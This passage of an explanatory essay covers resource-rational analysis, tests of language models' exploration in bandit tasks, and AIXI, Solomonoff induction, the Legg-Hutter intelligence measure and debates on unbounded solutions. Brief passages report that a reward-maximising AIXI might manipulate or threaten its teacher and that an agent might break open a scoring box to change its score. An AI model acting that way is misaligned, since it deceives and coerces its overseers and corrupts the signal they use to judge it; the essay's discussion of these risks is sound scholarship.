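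Russek and colleagues place their prediction at Marr's top level, the specification, and don't claim that players calculate the value of thinking. They say that various rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. For example, a player might slow down whenever two moves look about equally good.

Lieder and Griffiths want to get from the specification to the mechanism. In their method, the researcher defines the task and assumes which mental operations people can perform and what resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the best procedure under those assumptions, compares its predictions with people's behaviour, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. This is useful because it yields a definite procedure to look for. But the freedom to revise is also a risk, because an ingenious researcher could probably find some limit on memory or attention that makes almost any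 behaviour the best available.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objected that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from recommending a research method to claiming that people actually use their resources rationally. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that it is too early to know how far people do this. They also cite evidence against the claim. When people judge which way a field of dots is moving, they gather more information before answering than they would under the best strategy.

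### A network that learns when to think

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism that could do this in a brain. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, to choose between two or three snacks. At each step the network could get a noisy estimate of one snack's value or stop and choose. Its reward was the value of the chosen snack minus a small penalty for each estimate.

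Nobody programmed the network to calculate what another estimate would be worth, but after training it tended to sample the snacks whose value was most uncertain and to concentrate on the two that seemed best. The ideal strategy does this too, and so do people, judging by their eye movements. The researchers could read the network's current estimate of each snack's value, and how certain that estimate was, almost perfectly from its internal state.

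They then compared the network with recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures. Activity in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, alternated between representing the value of one picture and the value of the other, and the network's activity did the same. In both, the switches were more frequent when the rejected picture was more valuable.

This shows that a network can acquire a good strategy for thinking without calculating the value of each thought, because slow training has already shaped its responses. It doesn't prove that monkeys' brains use the same procedure, since different procedures could produce similar patterns of activity. The mechanism is also incomplete, because the network selected which snack to query, but a module written by the researchers stood in for memory and imagination by supplying the answers.

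### Do language models explore?

Exploring means choosing something that may not be the best option in order to learn more about it. Researchers often study exploration using a "multi-armed bandit", a set of imaginary slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player has to try enough machines to avoid missing a better one, without wasting many turns on the worse ones.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such a problem. In the main version, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The best button therefore fails on its first press in 40% of runs, so a player has to be willing to try it again.

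GPT-4 often explored too little. With a basic prompt, it never pressed the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of runs. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often to the end. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payout, and instructions to reason step by step.

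*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found similar problems in models with no direct instruction to explore, which often committed early to a worse option. *EVOLvE* (2024) reports that training on examples of near-optimal exploration let smaller models explore better than larger ones.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5. In one task, a model had 36 chances to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow peak. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum height on average. A script of a few lines reached 94% by spreading most of its guesses across the range and then searching near the best one.

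The gap was wider in a task with branching paths, some of which started well and then levelled off, while others started badly and kept improving. With 36 queries, GPT-5 got 58% of the highest possible reward, and a simple script again got 94%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting queries can't help an ideal searcher in these tasks, so the models must have used their single attempts badly.

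The names of the options may also affect how language models explore. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) varied the labels on the options in bandit problems about slot machines, farming and clothing recommendations, and concluded that the words' associations bias the models' exploration. An ideal agent might also use such associations as a first guess, but it would give them up as results came in.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated laboratory experiments with noisy results, so a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. Five language models had to divide a fixed budget between trying new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three spent most of it on retesting. On an artificial set of candidates, another model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic script.

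The value of information can identify both mistakes, but finding their causes required experiments. The three models that retested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave these models a list of untried candidates, the models retested less, and two chose much better on data from real proteins.

### Where the options come from

Calculations of the value of information start from a given set of possibilities, which Karim and Keon's list supplied. Hay and colleagues' theory begins with fixed sets of options and possible computations. Lieder and Griffiths' main equation for choosing a mental shortcut assumes that all possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, although they also give a version for people with limited information. In ordinary life, someone has to think of the options, the hypotheses and the questions worth asking.

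A missing hypothesis can make a valuable question look worthless. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A doctor who had never considered that bacteria might cause them would see no value in testing for bacteria, since no result could change the treatment. The calculation would be correct given the doctor's beliefs, but it could not suggest the missing hypothesis. (AIXI, the ideal agent, starts with every computable hypothesis and explores without needing a separate rule for it, but no real computer could run it.)

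Overlooking an option can also lead someone to investigate the wrong thing. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value, and finding out the exact value of either of the others reduces the payoff by 0.2. It is best to investigate the first option if the third is worth 0, but the second if the third is worth 1. Someone who overlooked a third option worth 1 would therefore investigate the first option instead of the second.

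One could argue that the hard part of intelligence is coming up with options, hypotheses and questions, and that the theory covers only the easy part. A defender could reply that thinking of new options is itself a kind of computation, whose value can be estimated. For example, a manager may know from experience that another hour of discussion usually produces a better plan, and can judge whether the improvement is worth the hour. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop looking, but it doesn't explain how people think of the plan.

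Evidence from language models suggests that generating options is sometimes, but not always, the hard part. Karim and Keon's results suggest that a shortage of good candidates can be the main obstacle. But *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models were good at suggesting a few promising actions from a very large set, and got worse at picking the best action from past results as tasks grew beyond a small size. In the hidden-curve task, the models searched badly even though every option was just a number between 0 and 10.

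Chess also counts against it, since the rules supply every legal move and choosing among them is still difficult. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, who by one estimate examined about three a second. The value of computation can explain why examining only a few positions is worthwhile if they are the right ones, but not how Kasparov found them.

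## AIXI and the universal measure of intelligence

AIXI is an ideal agent that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so unlike the doctors who blamed ulcers on stress, it can't overlook one. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

### Solomonoff induction

Anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that we choose 10 because we apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

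In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this principle into a calculation. His hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Each program is a string of zeros and ones. Every program that reproduces the data so far counts as a possible explanation, but its weight halves with each extra bit of length:

weight of a program = 2^−(length in bits)

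To predict what comes next, we add up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Suppose only two programs fit the numbers above, a 10-bit one that continues with 10 and a 25-bit one that continues with 58. The shorter program has 2¹⁵ times the weight, so the odds are 32,768 to 1 in favour of 10. If the next number is 58, we discard the shorter program and predict with the longer one.

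A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The ten million repeated zeros in Toby's puzzle have very low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A random string of the same length almost always needs a program about as long as itself.

Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes when a short program can generate the data. Suppose a 100-bit program produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and a predictor always chooses the digit predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong digit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. With a suitable coding, the total weight starts at no more than 1, and it never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ because the program that produces the sequence is never eliminated. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence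 continues.

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so measuring length requires choosing a reference machine. This choice matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a fixed translation program, so switching machines lengthens any hypothesis by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 200 bits long, the predictor could make at most 200 more mistakes.

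No real computer can carry out the full calculation. A program may run for a very long time without printing the next digit, and there is no general method for finding out whether it ever will.

### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas AIXI's actions affect what it sees next. In each cycle AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept, which consists of an observation o and a reward r. In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, it takes this action:

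aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the universal machine. The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. When U runs q on a list of actions, it prints the percepts those actions would bring. The last sum includes only programs that print exactly the percepts AIXI has already received, followed by one imagined future. A program that gets any past percept wrong is permanently excluded. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so 2^−ℓ(q) is Solomonoff's weight.

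Next, [rₖ + … + rₘ] adds up the rewards in that imagined future, from now until the end of AIXI's lifetime. Each Σ to the left adds up the results for all the percepts that might follow an action, with more heavily weighted futures counting for more.

Each max selects the best action at its point in the future. The max and Σ signs alternate because AIXI sees each percept before it chooses the next action. A chess program also alternates, between its own best move and its opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over what the environment might do. The argmax at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

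The programs are deterministic, but AIXI can handle chance. For example, a fair coin is equivalent to a large collection of programs, each with its own fixed list of heads and tails. Every toss eliminates about half of them and leaves the next toss as uncertain as before.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5, and a single cycle remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their relative weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 only if the first program is true, and action B earns a reward of 3 only if the second is true. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so AIXI picks A.

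If AIXI had first received an observation that ruled out the 3-bit program, the 5-bit program would have had all the weight. A would then have been worth nothing and B would have been worth 3, so AIXI would have picked B.

The bus passenger deciding whether to bet £4 made the same kind of calculation. But expected utility theory lets the passenger hold almost any consistent beliefs about the coin, while AIXI's probabilities follow from its history and the lengths of the programs.

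### How exploration follows from the formula

AIXI will sometimes give up reward to learn something, even though its formula contains no term for exploration. Suppose the two programs are as before, but A now earns 1 under both, so choosing it reveals nothing. B still earns 3 under the second program and nothing under the first. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 0.6 for B.

With three cycles left, AIXI could choose A every time and collect 3. If it tries B first, there is an 80% chance that it gets nothing, learns that the first program is true, and collects 1 from A in each of the other two cycles. There is a 20% chance that it gets 3 and can do so twice more. This plan is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, so AIXI tries B. (With two cycles left, the plans tie at 2.)

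B's advantage comes from the later max signs, which let AIXI's next actions depend on what B reveals. The formula therefore includes the value of information without a separate calculation.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses the Tiger problem, a standard test with a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time.

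Opening a door at random loses 45 on average. Opening the door that seems safe after listening once still loses 6.5 on average. But if an agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, the other door has about a 97% chance of being safe, and opening it gains about 6.7 on average. An agent that knows these odds and has enough time will therefore listen at least twice.

AIXI stops exploring when it expects the information to be worth less than the reward it would give up. Whether it stops at a sensible point depends on the weights it started with.

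### Legg and Hutter's measure

Hutter had ranked agents by the standard that AIXI maximises, and Legg and Hutter turned this ranking into a score. They first summarised many expert definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

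Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that earned 0.5 in each of the first two and nothing in the third would score 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. Legg and Hutter concluded for the same reason that Deep Blue would score very low. They ranked it below a simple program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

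An agent can raise its score by remembering more or by planning further ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide earns a small reward for resting and nothing for climbing, but sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting would in the same cycle. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

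The weights reflect an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted agents that use Occam's razor well to score higher, even though doing so sometimes leads to disaster.

Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note and every "no" loses it. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by the thirteenth note and will say "yes", not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player who missed the pattern might say "no" and live. The intelligent player still does better on average across environments, because most simple continuations of the pattern don't include a shooting.

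Yudkowsky's definition left open which domains count and how much each counts, but this measure specifies both. It avoids the "no free lunch" theorems by giving simple environments more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, that there is no principled way to choose the weights, now applies to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher.

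The measure places no limits on how an agent works internally. The formula treats the agent only as something that turns a history into a choice of action, so the agent could be a short program, a person pressing buttons or a function that no computer can calculate. Legg and Hutter cared about what a system could do, and they wanted a measure that would apply to any system.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to tests of this kind. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a table.

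They also left out efficiency, which Yudkowsky included a year later. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The measure favours agents that learn from little experience, since they start getting rewards sooner. But an adder that takes 256 steps would get the same score as one that takes three, as long as the environment waits for the answer.

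Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in many randomly generated environments. They didn't know how well a person would score, since the human brain specialises in information from human senses and might compare poorly with some learning algorithms.

### A solution that is not an algorithm

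In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve the problem of AI. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car would not, because nobody had stated exactly what that problem was. He proposed AIXI as a mathematical definition of AI.

Nine years later, Hutter (2012) made a stronger claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because it could learn any task that an agent can learn, and probably better than any other unbiased agent. He also considered the theory complete, because once someone has chosen the possible actions and percepts, the universal machine and AIXI's lifespan, the formula determines everything AIXI does except how it breaks ties.

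In the same sentence he called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A computer can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but it can't tell when it has done so. (It is a further question whether an ideal that no machine can run explains intelligence.)

Hutter had also designed a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to length l, allows each one time t per cycle, and follows the one with the best provable performance. The time it needs per cycle grows as t × 2ˡ. Even if l were only 800 bits, or 100 characters of ordinary text, each cycle would take about 10²⁴⁰ times as long as t.

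Hutter expected most of the abilities we associate with intelligence to follow from the formula. Planning is explicit in the alternating max and Σ signs, and knowledge would consist of the short programs that fit AIXI's history. Hutter also thought AIXI should be highly creative, because creativity helps an agent succeed, but he acknowledged that nobody had proved it. Logical reasoning is not built into the formula, and he wrote that it would be interesting to show that AIXI learns it because it earns reward.

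This resembles the argument that a squirrel needs a good memory to stay fed. An exact formula makes it possible to prove or refute such claims, but they remain conjectures until someone does.

AIXI would also start with no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagined it controlling a humanoid robot, with a reward that depended partly on the battery level and partly on a teacher. It would have to learn to see, speak and move, and without a teacher it would run out of battery.

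### The Monte Carlo approximation

Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues built the first practical agent that approximated AIXI directly. They replaced the sum over all programs and the search through all futures, the two parts of the formula that require too much computation.

Their agent considers only prediction suffix trees instead of every program. Each tree uses the most recent bits of the agent's history to give a probability that the next bit will be 1. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a tree can represent the rule that an opponent who has just won with rock will play rock again. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth, with more weight on simpler ones, without listing them. In the experiments, this depth limited the trees to the most recent 32 to 96 bits, depending on the experiment.

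To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures with its learned model, tries the promising actions more often, and averages the rewards. In the version of Pac-Man that the researchers used, a full search only four steps ahead would have covered about 2 × 10³¹ combinations of actions and percepts, whereas the agent simulated 500 futures before each planned move while learning the game.

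The agent received no rules for any of the games. It got close to the best possible performance on eight small problems, including the Tiger problem, a maze with a piece of cheese, tic-tac-toe and a poker game with three cards. The maze took 2,500 cycles of experience, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random took 500,000, and the poker game took 5 million. The agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learning programs in every comparison the researchers could run.

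Pac-Man was much harder. The agent could see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in a direct line, and it could smell food that was close enough. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

Unlike the ideal agent, this one has parts that researchers can change. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compared only the immediate actions and played randomly afterwards. The average reward barely changed on most of the problems. But in a harder Tiger problem, where the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 per cycle to −0.97. This suggests that a good model of the environment mattered more than deep planning in most of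 these games, but that an agent needs to plan when it has to take several steps in the right order.

The researchers acknowledged two main limitations. The agent does badly if it needs a large tree to predict its environment, so it could not realistically have handled camera images or sound. It also couldn't plan far enough ahead, so it largely lost the exploration that follows from AIXI's formula, and the researchers made it take random actions some of the time while it was learning.

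Hutter nevertheless thought the results answered the criticism that his work was only a theory. He hoped that a variant of the agent would learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. A few years later, the Deep Q-Network learned dozens of Atari games, but it used a neural network rather than AIXI's formula.

### When the reference machine makes AIXI stupid

The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction, but it can matter enormously for AIXI, as Hutter and the AI researcher Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The reference machine determines which programs are short, and therefore determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to its hypotheses before it has seen any evidence.

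Suppose we want AIXI to do nothing. We imagine an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent does anything else, all its rewards stop forever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. We choose a machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets 99% of the weight.

Rewards here range from 0 to 1. If AIXI acts, it has a 99% chance of getting nothing from then on, so it can expect at most 0.01. It will therefore do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. No evidence it sees in the meantime can change the 99% figure, because the hellish environment and the usual mixture predict the same percepts for an agent that does nothing.

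Solomonoff's predictor doesn't get stuck like this, because it sees the next digit no matter what it guessed. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so although it learns to predict those results correctly, it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior because it can make AIXI follow almost any fixed pattern of behaviour. For example, suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and it is following a rule that gets every third digit right. It can keep following the rule because it expects hell if it deviates, even though guessing at random would get half of the digits right on average.

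These priors have drastic effects on Legg and Hutter's scores. If one machine defines the measure and another gives AIXI a dogmatic prior, AIXI's score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. (The lowest score is slightly above zero, because some environments reward every agent.)

An ordinary AIXI can also get a terrible score if we change the machine that defines the measure. Suppose the new machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. We can also choose a machine that brings an agent that does nothing as close as we like to the highest possible score.

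In another construction, every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. The formula gives equal weight to every way of scrambling them, so every action has the same value to AIXI throughout its life.

Hutter proved in 2002 that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that this is true of every agent, however unintelligent, because we can always imagine an environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes any other. AIXI still gets the highest score when it and the measure use the same machine, but that follows from how Legg and Hutter built the measure. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard.

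### Replies to the bad priors

One reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. The one that scrambles actions has no program shorter than the number of cycles in AIXI's lifetime, and the construction fails if AIXI runs longer than the machine's designer planned. Leike and Hutter themselves called both machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple machines in 2007, and they expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

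But nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the natural machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, and found that the method gives no stable answer.

Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a trusted reference machine. Someone would still have to choose the trusted machine, and this rule might not exclude dogmatic priors. In the example with 99% of the weight on hell, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits. A translator in the other direction has to describe the behaviour that the prior enforces, but that description is very short when the behaviour is "do nothing".

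One can also make AIXI explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version that does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with 99% of its weight on the hell hypothesis would then act on its other hypotheses about one time in a hundred, and would soon discover that the hell hypothesis was false.

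But if hell did exist, the agent would end up there. Leike and Hutter warn that Lattimore's agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent could also meet Lattimore's standard by falling into a trap, since it would then do as well as any agent can inside the trap. These problems arise only when some mistakes are irreversible, as many real ones are.

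The replies make it plausible that AIXI would do well with a sensible machine and a safe way of exploring. But the theory doesn't specify which machines are sensible, so its users have to supply that knowledge. In 2003 Hutter called AIXI "parameter-free". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "nearly parameter-free", which is more accurate.

### What researchers now use AIXI for

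*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also changes the agent's objective. The original AIXI maximises only its total reward, and Hutter had suggested that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more. The new version can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and percepts, so its designers no longer have to express every goal as an external reward.

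Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, say 0.9. One interpretation is that the agent then has a 10% chance of dying. A reward-based agent earns nothing more after it dies, but a general utility function has to include a value for a life that ends early. The paper proves that a best policy still exists. It also studies the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that can handle probabilities that don't add up to 1.

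AIXI's hypotheses also don't include any world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. The framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* allows for such worlds, and for agents that are part of their own environment.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter are among its authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, is lower on the scale. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above AGI. An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

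Legg and Hutter's measure treats intelligence as a continuous quantity with a maximum. This lets Genewein and colleagues discuss progress from AGI to ASI without fixing an exact threshold for either. They don't calculate any scores, and they say they are not using the measure literally.

They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model, because AIXI starts learning from nothing and the model has already learned from a vast amount of text. A fair comparison would give AIXI the same text first. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage would be certain only as the range of tasks became very broad.

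AIXI also gives them a limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. No predictor makes fewer mistakes than Solomonoff induction on average across all computable environments. They use this limit, along with limits from physics and mathematics, to argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

They are more tentative about current methods. Because AIXI relies mainly on prediction, they suggest that training ever larger networks to predict, and then adding planning, might lead a long way toward superintelligence, but they call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

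Genewein and colleagues note that many people consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the long run, but they accept that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training systems on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This could give a system sensible expectations before it starts to act. AIXI with a dogmatic prior lacks such expectations and can't acquire them through its own behaviour.

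They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of recent progress in AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a design for a modern combustion engine. Thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from its heat, but an engineer still has to design the cylinders, valves and fuel supply.

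## Whether a solution with unlimited computing power counts as understanding

Hutter called AIXI a mathematical solution of the AI problem, although no computer can run it. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that such solutions teach us a great deal, because someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet know what the problem is. Critics reply that coping with limited computing power is most of what intelligence does.

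### From Poe to Deep Blue

In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes an unbounded solution, which would work on an impossibly large computer, from a bounded one, which works on a real computer. His main example is chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued correctly that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do the work of Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do anything.

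Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The games all end because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from the final positions. When it is White's turn, the position is won for White if at least one move leads to a position won for White, and lost if every move leads to a position won for Black.

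This answers Poe's objection. The machine has computed a response to every move the opponent could make, so it doesn't need to predict which one the opponent will choose. Each step of the search follows necessarily from the steps before it, even though the moves of the game don't.

No computer could finish the search. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 continuations, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million continuations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though these figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

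He therefore proposed searching only a few moves ahead and estimating who was winning at that point. A queen counts as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for badly placed pawns and for freedom of movement. In his example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first of the three.

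The practical program took its method of searching ahead and working backward from the ideal one, but its point values came from the experience of chess players. A perfect player doesn't need point values, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon joked that two such players would look at the board and, before making a move, either agree to a draw or one would resign.

Another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and programmers needed several more ideas on the way, including alpha-beta search. Yudkowsky argues that Poe could not have started, because without the idea of searching a tree of moves, he was "confused about the nature of the cognitive work". Yudkowsky thinks Shannon's outline would have helped Poe more than Deep Blue's far more complicated code. This seems right, because most of that code makes the machine play well in the time available, and Poe doubted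 that a machine could play at all.

People can still build a practical machine before they have a general solution. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built one that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, and he needed explicit rules only for that ending.

Shannon described a second machine that would play perfectly by looking up each of the roughly 10⁴³ positions in a dictionary of correct moves. This too would work with unlimited resources, and it could make exactly the same moves as the full search. But Poe would have learned very little from it, because the dictionary doesn't show what makes a move correct or how to fill in the entries. An unbounded solution therefore adds to our understanding only if it shows how the answer depends on the problem. The full search does this by giving "good move" an exact meaning, which supplies the top level in Marr's terms.

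Yudkowsky suggests testing whether we have got that far by trying to write the program. He imagines a philosopher whose theory is that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer could write the parts that display the board and accept moves, but not the part that calculates goodness, because the theory has a symbol for goodness, which makes it look exact, but no method for calculating it.

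### Diamonds on a Jupiter-sized computer

Soares used the same reasoning in 2015 to explain MIRI's research. He distinguished problems that we could solve by brute force with unlimited computing power, where we lack only a practical method, from problems that we couldn't solve even with that much power. MIRI chose to work on the second kind.

He considered answering questions about pictures to be a problem of the easier kind. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A limited version of AIXI could learn to give answers that score well. It would never need to know what was happening inside its hypotheses about the box, because the score is a number that comes out of the box. (The box has to be indestructible because the best way to get a high score might otherwise be to break it open and change the scoring.)

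Suppose we want a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four others. Nothing outside the computer supplies a score, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count them, but nothing in AIXI's hypotheses is labelled as an atom. The program may also discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it must still recognise diamond in its new model.

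Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this. People do something similar easily. For example, a jeweller who learns about quarks can still tell which stones are diamonds. By Soares's test, AIXI shows that we understand how to maximise a reward, but we don't yet understand how to pursue a goal about the world itself.

He didn't expect anyone to run the brute-force solutions. He compared them to probability theory, which is useful even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. For example, an engineer who knows the theory can tell that if a system starts by giving a fact zero probability, it will never learn that fact.

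The method can also mislead theorists. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants to build a better successor with the same goals. A theorist could assume that the AI checks what the successor would do by simulating it exactly, but this requires the AI to be larger than its successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. Assuming an exact simulation removes the difficult part of the problem, which is how to trust a mind that one can't fully predict. A theorist can also hide a difficulty by adding a term to the equations for "all other effects on the agent" and never explaining how to calculate it.

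### Brute force and hard puzzles

In 2012 a commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* doubted that AIXI was a step toward general AI, and compared it to a result about NP-complete problems. One such problem is whether a van can visit a list of towns and return home without exceeding a given distance. A proposed route is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds a short enough route quickly when the list is long. Many problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design are equally hard, in that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

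Proving that a new problem is NP-complete gives us another hard problem rather than a new way to solve the old ones. The commenter thought the same had happened in AI. People had said at various times that a machine would be intelligent if it had mechanised logic, good enough rules of thumb, a huge store of common sense, excellent data compression or Solomonoff induction. The commenter took each claim as evidence that the new problem was as hard as the old one.

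The comparison is even less favourable to unbounded solutions than the commenter suggested. With unlimited computing power, we can solve every NP-complete problem by trying all the candidates. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through 20 towns, and a few lines of code could check them all. Very similar code would solve the other problems, but writing it wouldn't teach us how delivery companies find good routes.

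Another reader replied that there may be no fast method for NP-complete problems, but we already know human-level intelligence is possible, because humans have it. This is a good reason to keep looking for an efficient method, but it isn't evidence that AIXI will help us find one, since evolution produced brains without AIXI.

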